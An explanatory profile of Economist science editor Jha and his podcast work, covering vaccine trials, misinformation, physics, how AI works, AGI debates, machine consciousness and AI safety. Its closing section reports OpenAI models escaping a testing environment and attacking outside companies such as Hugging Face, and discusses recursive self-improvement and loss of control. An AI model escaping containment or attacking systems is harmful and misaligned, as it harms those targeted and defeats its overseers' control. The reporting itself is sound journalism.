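For the fourth episode they spoke to Andrew Catchpole, lead scientist on the first trial to deliberately infect volunteers with the virus. In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers wait for people to catch the disease in daily life, so they may need tens of thousands of volunteers. Deliberate infection can give an early answer with far fewer, but it exposes healthy people to a known risk.

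The series followed one long-running story, so a listener who had heard about vaccine production in the third episode was better prepared for the eighth, on whether poorer countries would get a fair share. This is close to what Jha had said he wanted from journalism, a guide through a subject in which science, politics and economics keep affecting each other. The series may owe something to his Wellcome year, but The Economist already had other weekly podcasts in which its journalists talked through complicated subjects.

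By the final episode, people worldwide had received more than three billion vaccine doses, but cases were still rising in many places. Soumya Swaminathan, chief scientist at the World Health Organization, said solidarity between countries had been lacking. Jha and Loder followed the series with an online event, "The Booster Shot", where they took audience questions.

### Misinformation and public trust

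That October, Jha joined a European Science-Media Hub panel at a youth event run by the European Parliament. Hill (2021) reports the discussion in *Interactive dialogue on social media platforms can help build public trust*. The idea in the title came from Tiemo Wölken, a German member of the parliament, who answered viewers' questions live on the streaming service Twitch. He said that if he dodged a difficult question, people asked it again, and he thought they valued seeing him try to answer.

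Jha talked more about the harm that false information does. He said he had never really understood until the pandemic how many people misinformation could kill, and he predicted that climate misinformation would eventually kill more people than vaccine misinformation. He added that journalists had mostly dismissed it for years, which he now thought was a mistake.

The prediction is plausible but very hard to test. When someone refuses a vaccine and dies of covid-19, researchers can estimate how much the vaccine would have reduced the risk. Climate misinformation causes harm more indirectly, by delaying policies that would have cut emissions and prevented some later deaths. To measure that harm, researchers would have to estimate how long the delay was and how much of it was due to misinformation.

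Jha's warning also makes his position of a year earlier harder to defend. In 2020 he had been fairly relaxed about leaving corrections to scientists, and had said that the public had moved on from debating whether climate change exists. Simon Clark, a climate scientist and YouTuber on the same panel, showed how much work those corrections take. He moderated the comments under his videos, hid those that spread misinformation, and tried to set the tone within the first couple of hours, because the comments on a video with a million views are also seen a million times. Few scientists have time for that, and people who accept that the climate is changing can also still be misled about what would help, which Jha himself had found the hardest part of the subject to judge.

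## Science and technology editor of The Economist and host of Babbage

Jha has two jobs at The Economist, and only rough dates are available for the start of each. He was hosting *Babbage* by 21 October 2022, when the show's page on Player FM, a podcast directory, gave his name. A few months earlier his colleague Kenneth Cukier had presented *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?*, an episode about a Google engineer who claimed in June 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. Jha probably took over between the two, but he may have started earlier, because Cukier also presented two episodes on animal communication in early 2025, when Jha was certainly the host.

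Jha was still a correspondent in September 2020. He became science and technology editor sometime between then and March 2024.

An editor in this position normally runs a section of the paper, choosing what it covers, commissioning stories from correspondents and editing them. As host of Babbage, Jha interviews scientists, company bosses and his colleagues, usually for 35 to 40 minutes a week.

Geoff Carr, who was science and technology editor for many years before Jha, has a similar title, senior editor for science and technology. Both men took part in *The 2026 Nobel prizes for science*, an October 2026 episode from The Economist. At most newspapers a section editor runs a section, while a senior editor is an experienced journalist who writes and advises without running one. That is probably the difference here, though the titles alone don't confirm it.

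The Economist has left most of its articles unsigned since the nineteenth century, on the principle that the paper should have one voice and that an argument matters more than its author. Exceptions include long special reports and articles by outside contributors. Several people may have worked on an unsigned piece. The paper's leaders (the editorials at the front of each issue) give its position, which individual journalists may not share.

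The podcast does identify its speakers, but a host mostly asks questions. The Economist's notes for each episode describe the subject and the guests, so they are good evidence of what Jha and his producers thought worth covering and whom they trusted to explain it, but not of his own opinions.

### A telescope and a collider

In the summer of 2025 Babbage ran two episodes on the Vera Rubin Observatory, which stands 2,700 metres up in the Chilean Andes. According to The Economist, the observatory has the world's most powerful digital camera, with 3,200 megapixels, and will photograph the night sky repeatedly for ten years. The first episode covered the telescope and what astronomers hope to learn from it, such as how galaxies form and what dark matter is.

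The second episode followed the data from the summit to astronomers. At two bytes per pixel, one picture takes up 6.4 gigabytes, and the survey will generate hundreds of petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Nobody can look through that much by eye, so astronomers depend on software to pick out objects that have moved or changed. The new images were the obvious story that week, and it was a good decision to spend a whole episode on the data as well.

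Earlier that year Jha went to CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, to see the field he had once meant to work in. The Economist's *Babbage* notes describe the years since the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 as quiet. Jha met Mark Thomson, the laboratory's incoming head, and some of the engineers upgrading the Large Hadron Collider to produce many more collisions.

More collisions help because new particles would show up as a small excess over a large background. Ten times as much data would make any excess ten times bigger, but random variation in the background would grow only about 3.2 times, because it grows with the square root of the count. Any excess would therefore stand out roughly three times as clearly.

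### How AI works, in four parts

In March 2024, sixteen months after the launch of ChatGPT, Jha presented *The science that built the AI revolution*, a four-part series from The Economist. It was meant to explain how researchers had got from the first crude artificial neurons to the large language model behind ChatGPT. A large language model is an AI system trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language.

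Part one was about those neurons and how human intelligence relates to artificial intelligence. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total passes a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1. It switches on only when both inputs are 1 if the threshold is 1.5, and when at least one input is 1 if the threshold is 0.5. But no choice of weights and threshold will make a single neuron switch on only when exactly one input is 1, so researchers had to connect neurons in layers.

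The guests included the neuroscientist Daniel Glaser, two staff from UK Biobank, a large health study, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Daniela Rus. Brains inspired the early artificial neural networks, but artificial neurons leave out nearly all the complicated chemistry of a living cell.

Part two covered learning, and The Economist promised listeners the mathematics that makes it possible. The basic method is to measure the network's error and adjust each weight in the direction that reduces it. Take a network that multiplies its input by a single weight, *w*. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 1, so the network's answer is 2. The squared error is (2*w* − 6)², and its slope at *w* = 1 is −16. Moving *w* against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size raises *w* to 2.6 and the answer to 5.2. Another step raises the answer to 5.84. Large networks do the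 same with billions of weights, using a procedure called backpropagation to calculate all the slopes efficiently.

One guest, Anil Ananthaswamy, had written *Why Machines Learn*, a book on this mathematics. Two others, Pulkit Agrawal and Gabe Margolis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), work on robots, which have to learn from what happens when they move.

Part three was about why AI took off when it did, and the explanation was data and chips. The web supplied millions of pictures. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, one of the guests, had led the project to label them for ImageNet, a collection that researchers used to train and compare image-recognition systems. The chips were originally made for video games. To draw a three-dimensional scene, a graphics chip does the same simple arithmetic for a huge number of points at once, and a neural network needs much the same arithmetic.

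Robert Ajemian of MIT put this view most strongly. MIT News quoted him as saying that today's designs are not that different from those of the 1960s to 1980s, except that "back then they did not have big data and tremendous compute." He is right about backpropagation, which was well known by the late 1980s, but he understates the importance of the transformer, a 2017 network design that lets a model weigh every earlier word when it predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models use it.

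The last part, *How AI became generative*, was about the shift from models that recognise things to models that make them. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The guests included Kyle Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin, a linguist who distinguishes command of a language from the ability to reason in it. The distinction is useful because a model's fluent answers make it easy to assume that it can also reason.

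Jha had ended *The Jab* with a live question session, and The Economist did the same here, on 4 April.

### Is general intelligence a useful idea?

Six months later Jha returned to the subject with two episodes on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Several large technology companies describe AGI as their goal. The Economist's *AGI, part one* (2024) was about what the term means and whether it is useful for judging AI's progress.

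The guests already disagreed about this before the recording. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had argued in an essay the year before that the leading language models were already a form of AGI, because they could handle almost any subject. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has long warned that a model can do well on tests without forming the concepts people use. Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of "general". The language models of 2024 qualified if it means covering a wide range of subjects, but they had a much weaker claim if it means coping reliably with situations unlike anything in their training data.

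A week later, *AGI, part two* (2024) covered how to make models better at reasoning and understanding the world, and whether language models were the right technology to build on. Gary Marcus, professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. Steven Pinker of Harvard doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can have more of. Bengio, an AI pioneer, takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and worries about losing control of it. They made a good panel, although none of them worked for a company trying to build AGI.

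For The Economist's *AI for science*, Jha interviewed Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The premise was that AI will probably do the most good by speeding up science. Hassabis had a strong example in AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years.

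Google also sells AI, so both men had a commercial interest in the premise. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel prize for a gene-editing method, was a useful third guest because she could describe the difference AI was making in her laboratories.

### Hinton, LeCun and world models

Early in 2025 Jha interviewed Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the people who did most to create modern AI, about five weeks apart. They had shared the Turing award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio, but they disagree about what AI can do.

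LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, came first, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that reasons through problems before it answers. According to The Economist, LeCun thinks language models are not the way to build useful robots, driverless cars or personal assistants, because they understand too little about the physical world. He often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the two figures aren't really comparable, but text leaves out a lot that every child knows about how objects behave.

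Hinton argues in The Economist's *Geoffrey Hinton* that artificial neural networks can already think, reason and understand the world, and may eventually do so better than brains. He has argued elsewhere that a model can't predict the next word of a good answer without understanding the question. The episode's full title includes the words "AI is more human than you think", which is Hinton's opinion. Jha asked him why he holds it.

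Babbage returned to the argument in early 2026 with an episode on world models. A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often in response to a given action. A robot can use one to compare the likely results of several movements before carrying out the best. By then LeCun had left Meta and was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company set up to build such systems. His approach predicts a simplified description of the scene instead of every pixel, since a robot pouring coffee needs to predict where the cup will be, but not how light will reflect off each ripple. Google DeepMind's Project Genie, by contrast, generates scenes that a user can move around in.

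The Economist lists three outside guests: LeCun, Shlomi Fruchter of Google DeepMind and Cristóbal Valenzuela of Runway, which makes video-generating AI. All three were building world models, which made them well placed to explain the technology but less so to judge whether language models need it. A researcher who expected language models to learn the same things from more video and images would have tested LeCun's case better.

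### Computer-checked mathematics

Later that spring, Jha presented *Maths enters its AI era*, an episode on mathematics, a field where AI's answers are unusually easy to check. It started from the fact that models which had recently struggled with arithmetic were now solving complex conjectures. The guests were the Fields medallists Terence Tao and Maryna Viazovska, and Patrick Shafto of DARPA, the American defence research agency.

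Their subject was autoformalisation, the use of AI to translate mathematical proofs into a formal language that a program can check. A published proof skips steps that specialists can fill in for themselves, but the program requires every step to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Rewriting a proof this way by hand can take years. Because the program checks the AI's translation, mathematicians needn't trust the AI's reasoning.

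They have to check that it translated the theorem correctly. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. If the translation drops "greater than two", the statement is false, because two is not the sum of two primes. Disproving that statement would have no bearing on the actual conjecture.

Researchers also hope to put much of the mathematical literature into one formal language. A program could then search it for a result in one field that fills a gap in another. This was perhaps Jha's best choice of AI subject in 2026, because it let him cover a real advance with guests who could explain it precisely, without relying on anyone's forecast.

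### Could a machine be conscious?

In May 2026 Jha interviewed the writer Michael Pollan, whose book *A World Appears* is about the search for a scientific explanation of consciousness. They discussed humans first, then animals and plants, and then machines.

The topics The Economist lists include the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain activity that accompanies a conscious experience. To find them, researchers can show people a picture so briefly that they see it on some attempts and miss it on others, then compare the brain scans. This works because people can report what they saw, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. A language model has no biological neurons, and it learned to talk about experience from text written by people who have it, so its reports could sound convincing whether or not it is conscious.

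On 21 August Jha was a guest on The Intelligence, The Economist's daily podcast, hosted by Rosie Blau and Jason Palmer. His segment of *I, robot?* (2026) covered what consciousness is and whether machines can ever have it. The 24-minute episode also included a report on sexually transmitted infections and an obituary.

The next day's issue listed a piece called "Could AIs become conscious?" at the top of its contents (The Economist, 2026). *Could AIs become conscious?* (The News, 2026), which ran in Pakistan on the same date and was credited only to "Agencies", begins with the common belief that consciousness sets humans apart and with an encyclical in which Pope Leo distinguished people from bots. Jha had discussed the same question the day before, but the leader may not reflect his opinion. The Economist published it anonymously, so it is impossible to tell whether he wrote it, edited it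 or argued against it.

He returned to the subject in "How to read the AI mind", an episode recorded in Berkeley, California. The guests were Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research, and Robert Long and Derek Shiller of Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. The episode also covered mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity. The two subjects belong together because researchers in both want evidence that doesn't depend on the model's statements. However, whether a model is conscious is a separate question from whether it is dangerous.

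### Safety and the attacks of 2026

Hassabis came up again on 8 April 2026, this time as the subject, when Jha's guest was Sebastian Mallaby, who had spent three years with unusual access to Hassabis for a biography, *The Infinity Machine*. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was in a commercial and geopolitical race he had never expected, which raised the question of whether he could still build superintelligence safely. A race makes this harder because a laboratory that stops for extra tests may fall behind its competitors.

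Mallaby's access gave him details that other writers didn't have, but it also risks making him see events much as his subject does. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, so he had some part in making the contest commercial.

In June, Jha and Alex Hern, The Economist's AI writer, discussed recursive self-improvement with Max Tegmark in the paper's *What happens when AI builds itself?* Tegmark, an MIT physicist, leads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group best known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful models. In recursive self-improvement, a model builds a better model, which builds a better one still, without people to slow the process down. According to The Economist's notes, this may be only a couple of years away.

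How fast it would go depends on how the time between generations changes. If the first takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + …, which never exceeds 24 months however many generations there are. But if every generation needs at least three months to train and test, ten of them take at least thirty months. So the argument is partly about how much of the work is ideas and code, which a better AI can speed up, and how much is running experiments and building data centres. Jha had included artificial superintelligence as one of fifty possible catastrophes in *The Doomsday Handbook*, and fifteen years later it was in the news.

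That summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped from a testing environment and attacked outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Babbage covered this in two episodes, and Jha probably presented only one of them. In the spring of 2026, The Economist's episode notes listed him last, as host. Later notes omit the label but seem to still put the host's name last. The notes for *OpenAI's alarming escape* list Hern last and don't include Jha. Hern also seems to have stood in for him on several other episodes around then, including ones on air-conditioning and quantum computers.

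Hern's only outside guest was Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. The questions were why the incidents were so worrying and what they would mean for regulation. Miotti was a reasonable choice to discuss regulation, but an independent security researcher might have explained how much of the trouble came from the models' abilities and how much from a poorly isolated test.

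Jha is listed last on *Anatomy of an AI attack*, which followed an investigation into the Hugging Face case. He discussed its implications with Hern and Nikita Ostrovsky, another Economist journalist, with no outside guest. This format leaves out both OpenAI and its critics, but it gives a host more room to say what he thinks than an interview does.
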